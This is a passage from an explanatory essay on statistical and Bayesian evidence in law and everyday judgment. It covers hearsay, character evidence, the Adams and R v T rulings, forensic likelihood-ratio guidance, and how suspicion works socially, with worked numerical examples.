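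The supposed legal rule against relying on statistics alone may also be weaker than philosophers assume. Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, argue that American law has no general aversion to statistical proof, and that scholars have misread the cases. The DNA decisions support this view. It is therefore a mistake to treat a refusal to rely on statistics as a fixed feature of legal proof that any theory must explain. In the blue bus case, there is little reason for the reluctance once the woman has looked for other evidence and found none, especially if the companies share the cost. The reluctance is easier to justify for the prisoner, because he risks prison and can do nothing to distinguish himself from the other 99.

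### Suspicion and blame outside court

The same puzzle arises when people blame one another outside court. In a 2014 paper, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes someone who leaves a seminar room and returns to find her phone gone. Only Jake and Barbara were there. She knows nothing about either of them, but suppose she knows that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The odds are then 10 to 1 that Jake took it, a probability of about 91%. It would still be wrong to blame him. If a fairly reliable friend had reported seeing him take it, and this also made his guilt 91% likely, blaming him would be reasonable.

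Buchak concludes that blame depends on belief and that no probability can substitute for belief. Blame also isn't proportional to probability. A person who is 50% sure that Jake stole the phone should not be half as angry with him as she would be if she were certain. She should blame him as much as the seriousness of the theft warrants if she believes he did it, and not at all otherwise. If this is right, people who had only degrees of belief would have no way to decide whom to blame.

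Defenders of degrees of belief can reply that blaming, like prosecuting the charity's treasurer, is an act with a high threshold. That explains why suspicion at 50% does not justify blame, but not why a probability of 91% should justify it in one case and not in the other. To explain that, they need another difference between the cases, perhaps that Jake does not control men's habits in general and so could not have avoided suspicion. Günther agrees with Buchak that blame depends on belief, but he thinks belief should fit the probabilities. With only two suspects and uneven odds, his theory would permit a belief that Jake took the phone, so it does not support Buchak's verdict.

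Rima Basu, another philosopher, goes further, arguing that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. In an example by Basu and Mark Schroeder, a man who has been sober for eight months goes to a reception and refuses every drink, but a guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells the wine and concludes that he has been drinking. Her belief hurts him, whatever she says. Basu thinks people owe it to one another not to treat each other merely as things to predict.

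Some of these wrongs are also mistakes about evidence. Suppose the husband had a 5% chance of relapsing that evening, a 90% chance of smelling of wine if he had been drinking, and a 10% chance if he had not. The smell then has a likelihood ratio of 9 but raises the probability that he drank to only 32%. If his wife had used Bayes' rule, she would not have believed that he had been drinking.

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a party at a Washington club where few members but many of the staff were Black. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. He replied that the club's attendants were all in uniform. She had relied on a statistic about Black men at the club and overlooked the much stronger evidence of his clothes.

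Basu's claim matters most when the statistics are accurate and no other evidence is available. Suppose that members and staff dress alike and that 90% of the Black men in the building work there. Critics say that the woman cannot owe Franklin an inaccurate estimate, and that any wrong lies in how she acts on an accurate one. Basu and Moss each develop a version of another reply, that belief requires more evidence when a mistake would be morally worse. The woman could then keep her 90% estimate without believing that Franklin was an attendant, and she would ask someone at the desk for her coat.

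This seems the better answer, but it leaves a problem that the action threshold misses, because the threshold weighs the harms of one decision at a time. If fifty guests each rely on the same 90% probability, they all make the same mistake, and Franklin receives all fifty coat checks while the white members receive none.

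## Why courts keep fixed standards

A court's rules affect many people, who adapt to them. The friend who hears from the commissioner that Wulky Wilkinsen runs the city's crime only has to decide whether to believe it. A court that accepted the remark would also have to consider what commissioners would say once they knew that courts would act on such remarks.

### When one man's word is enough for prison

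In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, Yudkowsky concedes that locking up everyone whom a police commissioner accuses might work quite well at first, catching many crime bosses and few people the commissioner merely disliked. But the bosses would take more trouble to stay anonymous, and unchecked power would attract corrupt people. Over time, the city would lock up fewer real bosses and more innocent people.

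Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 of a city's 100,000 adults are crime bosses.

| | Bosses he names | Innocent people he names | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a person he names is a boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His word has no legal force | 9 | 1 | 45,000 | 90% |
| His word is enough for prison | 5 | 15 | 1,700 | 25% |

In the bottom row, his word is still strong evidence, but three out of four people imprisoned on it are innocent. A Bayesian court could lower the ratio as his word became less reliable, but it would need to know how many of the people he named were innocent. A city that convicts on his word keeps no independent record of this, and its statistics would count every prisoner as a crime boss caught.

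A commenter on the essay noticed that the friend benefits from the court's refusal, since the commissioner's remark is believable partly because he gains nothing by making it. Another commenter replied that lying in court is also harder and riskier, because a witness has to explain how he knows and could be charged with perjury. Courts do let the commissioner testify to what he saw, under oath and subject to questioning by Wilkinsen's lawyer. They refuse statements he can make without those checks. Yudkowsky offers no data on how fast the corruption would spread, so the argument supports requiring some check on accusers but doesn't show how strict it should be.

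### What hearsay and character rules leave out

The Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen had a similar worry about hearsay. He thought admitting it would tempt lazy judges to settle for second-hand reports and "open a wide door to fraud". Yet he accepted that a policeman who ignored hearsay while preparing a case would be negligent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A private reasoner can discount hearsay instead of ignoring it. Suppose a neighbour has an 80% chance of saying that she saw the accused leave a house if he did leave, and a 10% chance if he did not, so her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 8. Now suppose that only the postman testifies, repeating what she told him, and that there is a 20% chance he made the story up and would tell it whatever had happened. The chance of hearing the story is then 84% if the accused left and 28% if he did not, which gives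 a ratio of 3, whereas a court that excludes the story treats the ratio as 1.

The court may still hear the neighbour's words for another purpose. In *Subramaniam v PP* (1956), the Privy Council, which heard appeals from British territories, held that the hearsay rule only forbids using an out-of-court statement as proof that the statement is true. The commissioner's friend could therefore repeat the remark about Wilkinsen to explain why he left town in a hurry.

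Dale Nance, who thinks a party should lose if it fails to produce expected evidence, sees the hearsay rule as an incentive to find better evidence. A lawyer who can't have the postman repeat what the neighbour said has to call the neighbour, whose testimony has a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of 3. This works only if the neighbour is alive and willing to testify, which is one reason the rule has many exceptions.

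Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, argues that a rule can be more accurate than case-by-case judgment even if it sometimes excludes good evidence, because judges and jurors may be bad at telling good hearsay from bad. Critics such as Larry Laudan reply that nobody has strong evidence for this. The example suggests that Schauer's argument depends on the quality of the hearsay. Excluding hearsay with a likelihood ratio of 3 treats the ratio as 1, which is an error of a factor of 3. Jurors would make a larger error only if they treated the ratio as more than 9, which would mean trusting the postman more than the neighbour herself. But if there were an 80% chance that the postman had invented the story, the ratio would be under 1.2. Ignoring his story would then do almost no harm, while believing him as if he were the neighbour would do a lot.

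Alex Stein defends the hearsay rule as a way of allocating risk. The accused cannot cross-examine a neighbour who isn't in court, so admitting her words makes him bear the risk that she was mistaken or lying. On this view the rule can be right even if it makes verdicts slightly less accurate overall.

Rules on character evidence exclude stronger evidence. Under Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a prosecutor may not use a person's character or past crimes to argue that he acted the same way this time. In the burglary example in the previous section, a previous conviction had a likelihood ratio of 74, which someone reasoning privately would not ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the proverb "give a dog a bad name and hang him" to express the usual moral objection to using such evidence.

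There is also a Bayesian reason for caution. If the police look for burglars only among people with convictions, everyone they charge will have a conviction, whether guilty or innocent. Among those defendants the record has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a juror who multiplied the odds of guilt by 74 would be counting the reason for the arrest as new evidence. If the police found the defendant in some other way, the record is still some evidence of guilt, and the rule does make verdicts less accurate.

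The philosopher Jeremy Bentham opposed nearly all these rules. He thought a court's job was to apply the law to the true facts, and would have excluded relevant evidence only if it was superfluous or would cause too much delay, expense or trouble. His critics say he undervalued fair procedure and trusted officials too much, which is also Yudkowsky's worry about the commissioner. Some historians explain the rules as protection for untrained jurors, but judges may make the same mistakes with more confidence. A judge sitting alone also has to read evidence before excluding it, and cannot then forget it.

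### Verdicts that have to last

Bayesian updating has no fixed stopping point, because new evidence may always change the probability. Suppose a court finds for a plaintiff at a probability of 51%. A new fact with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 then lowers the probability to 48%, and another with a ratio of 1.2 raises it to 53%. If the court followed the probability, the money would change hands each time, and neither party could count on keeping it. Courts therefore stop taking evidence, and afterwards reopen a case only for something substantial, such as the test results that the pathologist had kept from Sally Clark's lawyers.

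Fixed rules also let people prepare. A landlord who knows that a court will want to see a signed lease can keep one. If each judge instead used their own prior, the result would depend on which judge heard the case, just as the jurors who heard the same witness ended with probabilities of 5% and 83%.

Charles Nesson, who invented the case of the hundred prisoners, argued in 1985 that courts should produce verdicts that the public can accept as statements about what happened. If people hear that a man went to prison because he killed a guard, they learn not to kill, but if they hear that he went to prison because the evidence made his guilt 95% likely, they may learn only to leave less evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the hearsay rule supports this kind of acceptance in two ways. A court that has heard the witnesses directly can claim to know more than the public does, and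 there is less danger that the original speaker will appear after the trial and deny the story.

Acceptance is a risky goal, because the public can accept a wrong verdict. Excluding a speaker's words doesn't make them true or false. The verdict is more stable partly because it doesn't rely on something that could later be disproved, and partly because nobody has checked whether the words were true. Nesson's argument is most persuasive when a rule makes verdicts both more acceptable and more accurate, as when it forces a lawyer to find the neighbour.

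### Numbers, doubts and the trial of Denis Adams

Among other objections to mathematics in court, Laurence Tribe argued in 1971 that numbers lead jurors to neglect whatever is hard to quantify. An expert can say that one person in a million would match a trace, but nobody can put a figure on the chance that the police planted it, so a juror focused on the calculation may overlook that possibility.

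Legal probabilists answer that the juror should also put a rough number on the doubt about planted evidence, because a risk of planting limits the likelihood ratio just as a risk of laboratory mix-ups does. A proper calculation draws attention to the doubt. But Tribe was predicting what real jurors would do, and the evidence on that is mixed. Mock jurors usually give large ratios far too little weight, yet a real jury convicted the Collinses after hearing a figure of 1 in 12 million.

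An English rape trial put the probabilists' answer into practice. The DNA of the defendant, Denis Adams, matched semen from the victim, and the prosecution put the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in 200 million. Almost all the other evidence favoured him. The victim had described a man aged 20 to 25, and Adams was 37, according to the Open University. She failed to pick him out at an identity parade, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi that the prosecution did not challenge.

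Adams's defence wanted the jury to give every item of evidence a number, and the prosecution accepted that the method was valid. In *Appealing statistics*, the statistician Peter Donnelly (2007) describes having to explain Bayes' theorem to the judge and jury. *Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (Aitken and Taroni, 2008) gives the illustrative figures. The starting odds were 200,000 to 1 against guilt. The victim's evidence was 10% probable if Adams was guilty and 90% if he was innocent, and the alibi was 25% probable if he was guilty and 50% if he was innocent. The defence also argued that the match probability might be 1 in 20 million or 1 in 2 million. The table shows the result for each match probability.

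| Chance of a coincidental match | Probability of guilt from the DNA and starting odds | After adding the victim's evidence and the alibi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 99.9% | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 99% | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 91% | 36% |

The victim's evidence and the alibi are both weak, with likelihood ratios of 1/9 and 1/2, but on the middle figure they together still bring the probability below the 90% that judges typically require for a conviction.

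The jury convicted Adams in January 1995, and the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in April 1996, according to Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* The judges said that Bayes' theorem plunged jurors into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity", and that jurors should use common sense and their knowledge of the world. A second jury also heard about the Bayesian method and convicted Adams, and the court dismissed his appeal. It called such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment" and ruled that, in cases without special features, experts should not encourage juries to put numbers on non-scientific evidence.

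The judges were probably right about jurors, since in experiments hardly anyone updates by the stated ratio even after an explanation. But common sense, the alternative they offered, does not settle how much an alibi should count against 1 in 200 million, and the table shows that the answer matters. In July 1996 the same court considered DNA evidence again, in a case about a different man named Adams. *Regina v Doheny, Adams* reports Lord Justice Phillips as saying that the significance of DNA evidence "will depend critically upon what else is known about the suspect". A Bayesian would express that other knowledge as a prior, and the court wanted jurors to reason in roughly this way but without the arithmetic.

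### The footwear marks in *R v T*

*R v T*, a 2010 decision of the Court of Appeal, concerned the arithmetic that experts do before they testify. A jury had convicted T of murder, partly because of marks that could have come from his Nike trainers. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, explain how the expert reached his opinion. Of the shoes his laboratory had examined, 20% had the same sole pattern, which gave a likelihood ratio of 5. About half of such shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Including size and damage brought the combined ratio to roughly 100.

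He then looked up 100 on his employer's verbal scale and reported "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the claim that T's trainers had made the marks. The calculation did not appear in his report or his testimony. The judges called the undisclosed use of likelihood ratios "contrary to principles of open justice" (quoted in StatsChat, 2011).

The judges also distrusted the data. Under cross-examination, the expert had said that Nike distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole between 1996 and 2006, and that about 3% were size 11, T's size. Shops in the United Kingdom had sold some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. Those figures suggest a likelihood ratio of about 13,000 for pattern and size together, or 25,000 with wear. If the other evidence had made it 0.1% likely that T's trainers left the marks, the laboratory's ratio of 100 would raise that to 9%, and a ratio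 of 25,000 would raise it to 96%. A jury could not have known that the ratio could be calculated from either set of data. The laboratory's ratio may be the better one, because the shoes that police send to laboratories probably resemble criminals' shoes more than the nation's shoes do.

The court ruled that footwear experts should not use likelihood ratios or other formulae to reach their opinions. More generally, it said that experts should use likelihood ratios only for DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. In T's case, it preferred the statement that his shoes "could have made" the marks.

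Redmayne and colleagues welcomed the court's demand for openness but thought its preferred wording was worse than the original. The statement that T's shoe "could have made" a mark is consistent with any other shoe having made it, and jurors may still hear "could have" as "probably did". Redmayne's group also argued that the decision binds courts only on footwear, and that the judges were wrong to cite the second *Adams* ruling, which was about jurors, not experts. *Evidence evaluation* (2011), a response by forensic scientists, warned that people would think the judgment opposed logical interpretation in general. According to *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court*, the method is a way of reasoning that doesn't require a database.

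The details of the case support the critics on one point, that stating the numbers lets others find an expert's mistakes. According to the Open University's *Bayesian skepticism*, the damage on T's trainers did not correspond to the marks, and the expert gave this a likelihood ratio of 1. A mismatch should have had a ratio below 1, which would have helped T. Anyone could find that mistake once the numbers were disclosed. An expert who goes straight to "moderate support" from experience has still estimated how common such shoes are, but nobody can check the estimate.

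Later decisions made the ban look odd. In *R v South* (2011), the court let a footwear expert use the verbal equivalent of a likelihood ratio as long as he did not call it scientific. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) explains that he could even say how likely it was that a particular shoe had made the mark, if this was a personal judgment from experience. That is a stronger claim than a likelihood ratio because it also requires a prior.

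In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), the Court of Appeal considered three trials involving mixtures of several people's DNA. The experts could not calculate a match probability, so they relied on experience. One called it "rare" to find all of a defendant's DNA components in such a mixture by chance, and another preferred "somewhat unusual". Although the judges knew of a study in which 17 scientists had given varying opinions on the same mixed profile, they held that a jury may hear such an opinion if its basis is reliable enough and the judge makes clear that it has no statistical foundation. In one of the trials, the judge had excluded evidence from a professor of statistical genetics who had refined a method for analysing mixtures.

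### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Courts in England and Wales now admit expert evidence if it is relevant, necessary, "sufficiently reliable", and from a competent witness. The Court of Appeal applied this test to bite marks in *R v Hedges* (2025). A jury had convicted Sian Hedges and her partner of murdering her 18-month-old son. A forensic dentist had testified that a mark on the boy's back was probably a bite, that the partner's teeth could not have made it, and that Hedges's could have. The defence cited research in which 23 dentists, many of them students or beginners, disagreed about photographs of suspected bites, and some changed their answers eight weeks later.

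The court refused permission to appeal. The dentist had said only that she "could have" made the mark, which would be very weak evidence against someone picked from the whole country. But only two adults had been in the caravan, so if the mark was a bite and the dentist was right to rule out one of them, the other made it. The judges left the jury to decide whether he could reliably rule anyone out, which was the weak point in the evidence.

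Forensic scientists have moved back towards likelihood ratios. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (January 2026), guidance for England and Wales, has different instructions for different kinds of data.

| What the expert's probabilities rest on | What the expert should report |
|---|---|
| Plenty of good, relevant data | A numerical likelihood ratio |
| Limited data that another expert can inspect | A range, such as between 10 and 100, with a phrase from a verbal scale |
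| Experience alone | A phrase only, with a warning that other experts may differ |

The regulator gives the sole pattern, size and wear of a footwear mark as an example of observations that may together have a high likelihood ratio. These are three of the features whose ratios the expert multiplied in *R v T*. The regulator cannot overrule a court, so a defence lawyer could still cite *R v T* against a footwear expert who follows the guidance.

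On the regulator's scale, observations with a ratio between about 1 and 3 "do not assist". Like the European scale, it can therefore hide the combined strength of several weak findings. The regulator allows experts to combine observations before choosing a phrase, and warns them against counting overlapping ones twice. But the combined strength can still be hidden if different experts examine the glass, the fibres and the shoes, and each tells the jury that the result is no help.

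In *Algorithms on Trial*, Sallavaci argues that the criticism that likelihood ratios conflict with the presumption of innocence rests on misunderstandings. An expert who reports a likelihood ratio doesn't say which side is more likely to be right, and the regulator leaves that question to the court. But the second *Adams* ruling normally prevents anyone from showing jurors how to combine a likelihood ratio with an alibi.

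### Employers, newspapers and friends

Most accusations never reach a court, and the reasons for fixed standards apply to some of these more than others. The corruption argument applies wherever an accusation is enough to bring a penalty. A company that dismisses anyone a manager accuses lets managers remove people they dislike, and a newspaper that prints every anonymous tip will get more tips from people with grudges. An accuser gains much less by turning one friend against another, though gossip can eventually have the same effect.

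The hearsay rule is less useful to an employer than to a court. A company investigating a theft can telephone the neighbour after hearing from the postman, and it has no jury to shield from what either of them says. English employment law reflects this. Since a 1978 case involving British Home Stores, the usual question after a dismissal for misconduct has been whether the employer honestly believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. The employer doesn't have to prove the employee's guilt.

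Universities can expel students, so equal treatment and a fair chance to question the evidence matter nearly as much there as in court. American universities have long argued over whether sexual misconduct cases should require a preponderance of the evidence or clear and convincing evidence. A newspaper can't fully undo an accusation, because many people who read it will never see the correction. That justifies requiring more evidence before printing a name than before assigning a reporter to the story.

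Friends need few rules because they know the people they listen to. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that he would want scientific evidence from someone he distrusted, but only ordinary evidence from someone he trusted. An institution cannot rely on trust in this way because it has to judge strangers by what other strangers say.

The slogan #BelieveWomen, which spread after women began publicly accusing powerful men of sexual assault, seems to conflict with the presumption of innocence. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger distinguishes the questions this raises in law from those it raises in ordinary life. The slogan could mean that people should stop discounting an accusation because a woman made it, that they should believe her, or that an accusation should be enough to punish someone. Only the third meaning conflicts with the legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof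 on the prosecution. A friend who believes the accuser isn't conducting a trial, so she breaks no rule of criminal procedure.

Outside court, the important question is how strong an accusation is as evidence, which depends partly on what accusations lead to. Suppose that, before anyone accuses him, there is a 1% chance that a man has assaulted a colleague. This figure and the others in the table are invented, and are not estimates of how often real accusations are false.

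| | Chance she accuses him if he did it | Chance she accuses him if he did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusations rarely lead to anything | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 67% |
| An accusation alone costs him his job, and false ones increase | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 29% |
| The same, but more victims also come forward | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 50% |

The middle row shows the corruption argument again. Taking accusations seriously also encourages true ones, an effect the argument leaves out and the last row includes. An accusation is then weaker evidence than in the top row, but more than twice as many offenders are accused. A workplace can keep much of that benefit by promising to investigate every accusation without promising to punish on the accusation alone.

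### Private suspicion as a punishment

These arguments favour a common compromise, in which people believe whatever probability the evidence supports but impose public penalties only after proof. The trustees did this when they thought their treasurer was 30% likely to be guilty, asking him for receipts but not suspending him. The objection is that private suspicion can punish people too. A man whom nobody will hire or invite to dinner has been penalised without a hearing.

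Decisions that are each reasonable can together do more harm than good, because their harms may not simply add up. Suppose 40 acquaintances each think there is a 30% chance that a man steals from his hosts. A host who invites him loses 5 units if he is a thief, and an innocent man loses 1 unit when a single host drops him. Each host drops him, because the expected loss from inviting him, 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, exceeds the expected harm of dropping him, 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. But an innocent man dropped by all 40 loses his whole social life, which might harm him by 200 units instead of 40. The expected harm of dropping him is then 0.7 × 200 = 140, while the hosts together save 0.3 × 5 × 40 = 60. This result depends on the assumption that losing everyone is much more than 40 times as bad as losing one friend, which is surely true for most people.

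The hosts may also be wrong about the 30%, because people who hear the same rumour from several friends tend to treat each telling as new evidence. If the hosts also count the fact that others have stopped inviting him as evidence, the error grows.

People do not have to act as if a man were innocent just because a court did not convict him. If he is 10% likely to be dangerous, nobody has to leave a child with him. Such precautions protect the people who take them, and the man may never notice. Repeating the suspicion to others is much closer to a sanction, because the speaker cannot control how many listeners will act on it or whether they will remember that the probability was only 10%.

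The compromise therefore works best for suspicions that people keep to themselves or act on in small ways. Once a group begins to exclude someone, it is imposing a penalty and has more reason to tell him what people suspect and hear his answer, as a court would. That isn't always safe, and someone who fears him may do better to keep her distance and warn only people who face the same risk.
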